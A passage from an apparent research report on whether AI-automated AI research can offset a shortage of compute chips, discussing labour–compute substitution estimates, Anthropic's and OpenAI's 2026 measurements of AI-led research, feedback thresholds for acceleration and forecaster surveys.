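| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |

Epoch AI used −0.4, based on American manufacturing, and estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson thinks AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He points out that the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed only about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold change.

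The estimates also account for extra workers but not for smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median.

Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If an algorithm needs half as much compute, the chips can run twice as many. He also responds to the possible objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are useful. Over the past decade, he argues, the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

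This reply is weaker for a single company. Since 2023, OpenAI's compute has grown about as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, so it may have been able to run roughly as many large experiments as before.

Preventing a delay in 2027 would take much less than an intelligence explosion. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, and compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. Algorithms would then have to improve sixfold a year to keep effective compute on its old path. But in the time-horizon model, having fewer chips for experiments would slow algorithmic progress to about 1.7-fold a year. AI would therefore have to speed up algorithmic research more than threefold to make up the difference.

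By the formula above, that takes about 11 times as much research labour if ρ is 0 and about 33 times as much if ρ is −0.4. So even on a fairly pessimistic view of compute limits, AI researchers could make up for the shortage at first. They would need still more labour to continue doing so as ideas became harder to find.

### What companies measured in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported rapid growth in their use of AI for research. Anthropic's index of research automation sorts tasks into levels, from no AI involvement to fully autonomous AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

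IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic relied on its own product to judge how much of the work that product was doing.

Even if the 26% is right, it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, so the gain could be larger. But The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

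OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company probably wouldn't have done this unless AI was useful to its researchers. But AI agents can only partly make up for a shortage of chips, because they run on chips too. Anthropic had around 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. In a shortage, running such agents would leave fewer chips for the experiments they were designing.

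Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which one extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If gaining one point makes researchers 15% more productive, and their extra work improves algorithms by another 15%, that improvement is enough to gain the next point. If algorithms improve by more than 15%, progress accelerates by itself.

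Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain was 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive in the spring of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also warns that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4% per point.

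Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9%, each ECI point that comes from more chips or researchers leads to another 0.6 of a point, which leads to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of about two and a half points. But if the growth of chips and researchers halves, the progress from feedback halves too. So as long as the feedback stayed below the threshold, AI research would raise the whole trend but wouldn't protect it from a shortage.

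It is uncertain whether the actual gain is below the threshold. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that research inputs also triple. If algorithms improved tenfold a year from the same inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and an actual gain of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

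The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If productivity doubled over the last five of those 16 points, it rose by about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Two of the paper's authors concluded in a note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a strong acceleration was unlikely. Experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the 2026 evidence appeared.

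That evidence still has a serious gap, because it comes from companies whose compute was growing quickly. Anthropic's internal capability index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, but its spending on compute was also growing fourfold a year, so the acceleration can't show what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also makes compute a condition, saying that the trend points to AI that can build its own successor "given enough compute".

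A company could test this directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents for the extra labour, which would be cheaper than hiring people. Without such an experiment, estimates of ρ for AI research are mostly guesses. An earlier attempt to estimate how well labour replaces compute, based on changes in their prices, was inconclusive.

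AI research could also run into limits unrelated to the number of chips. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents brings more repetition and waste. Some gains also have a low ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed, improving the program can at most double its speed.

The gains are also likely to be uneven, because AI agents are best at research whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. So in a shortage, time horizons on software tasks could stay close to the trend while progress towards powerful AI, as Amodei more broadly defines it, fell behind.
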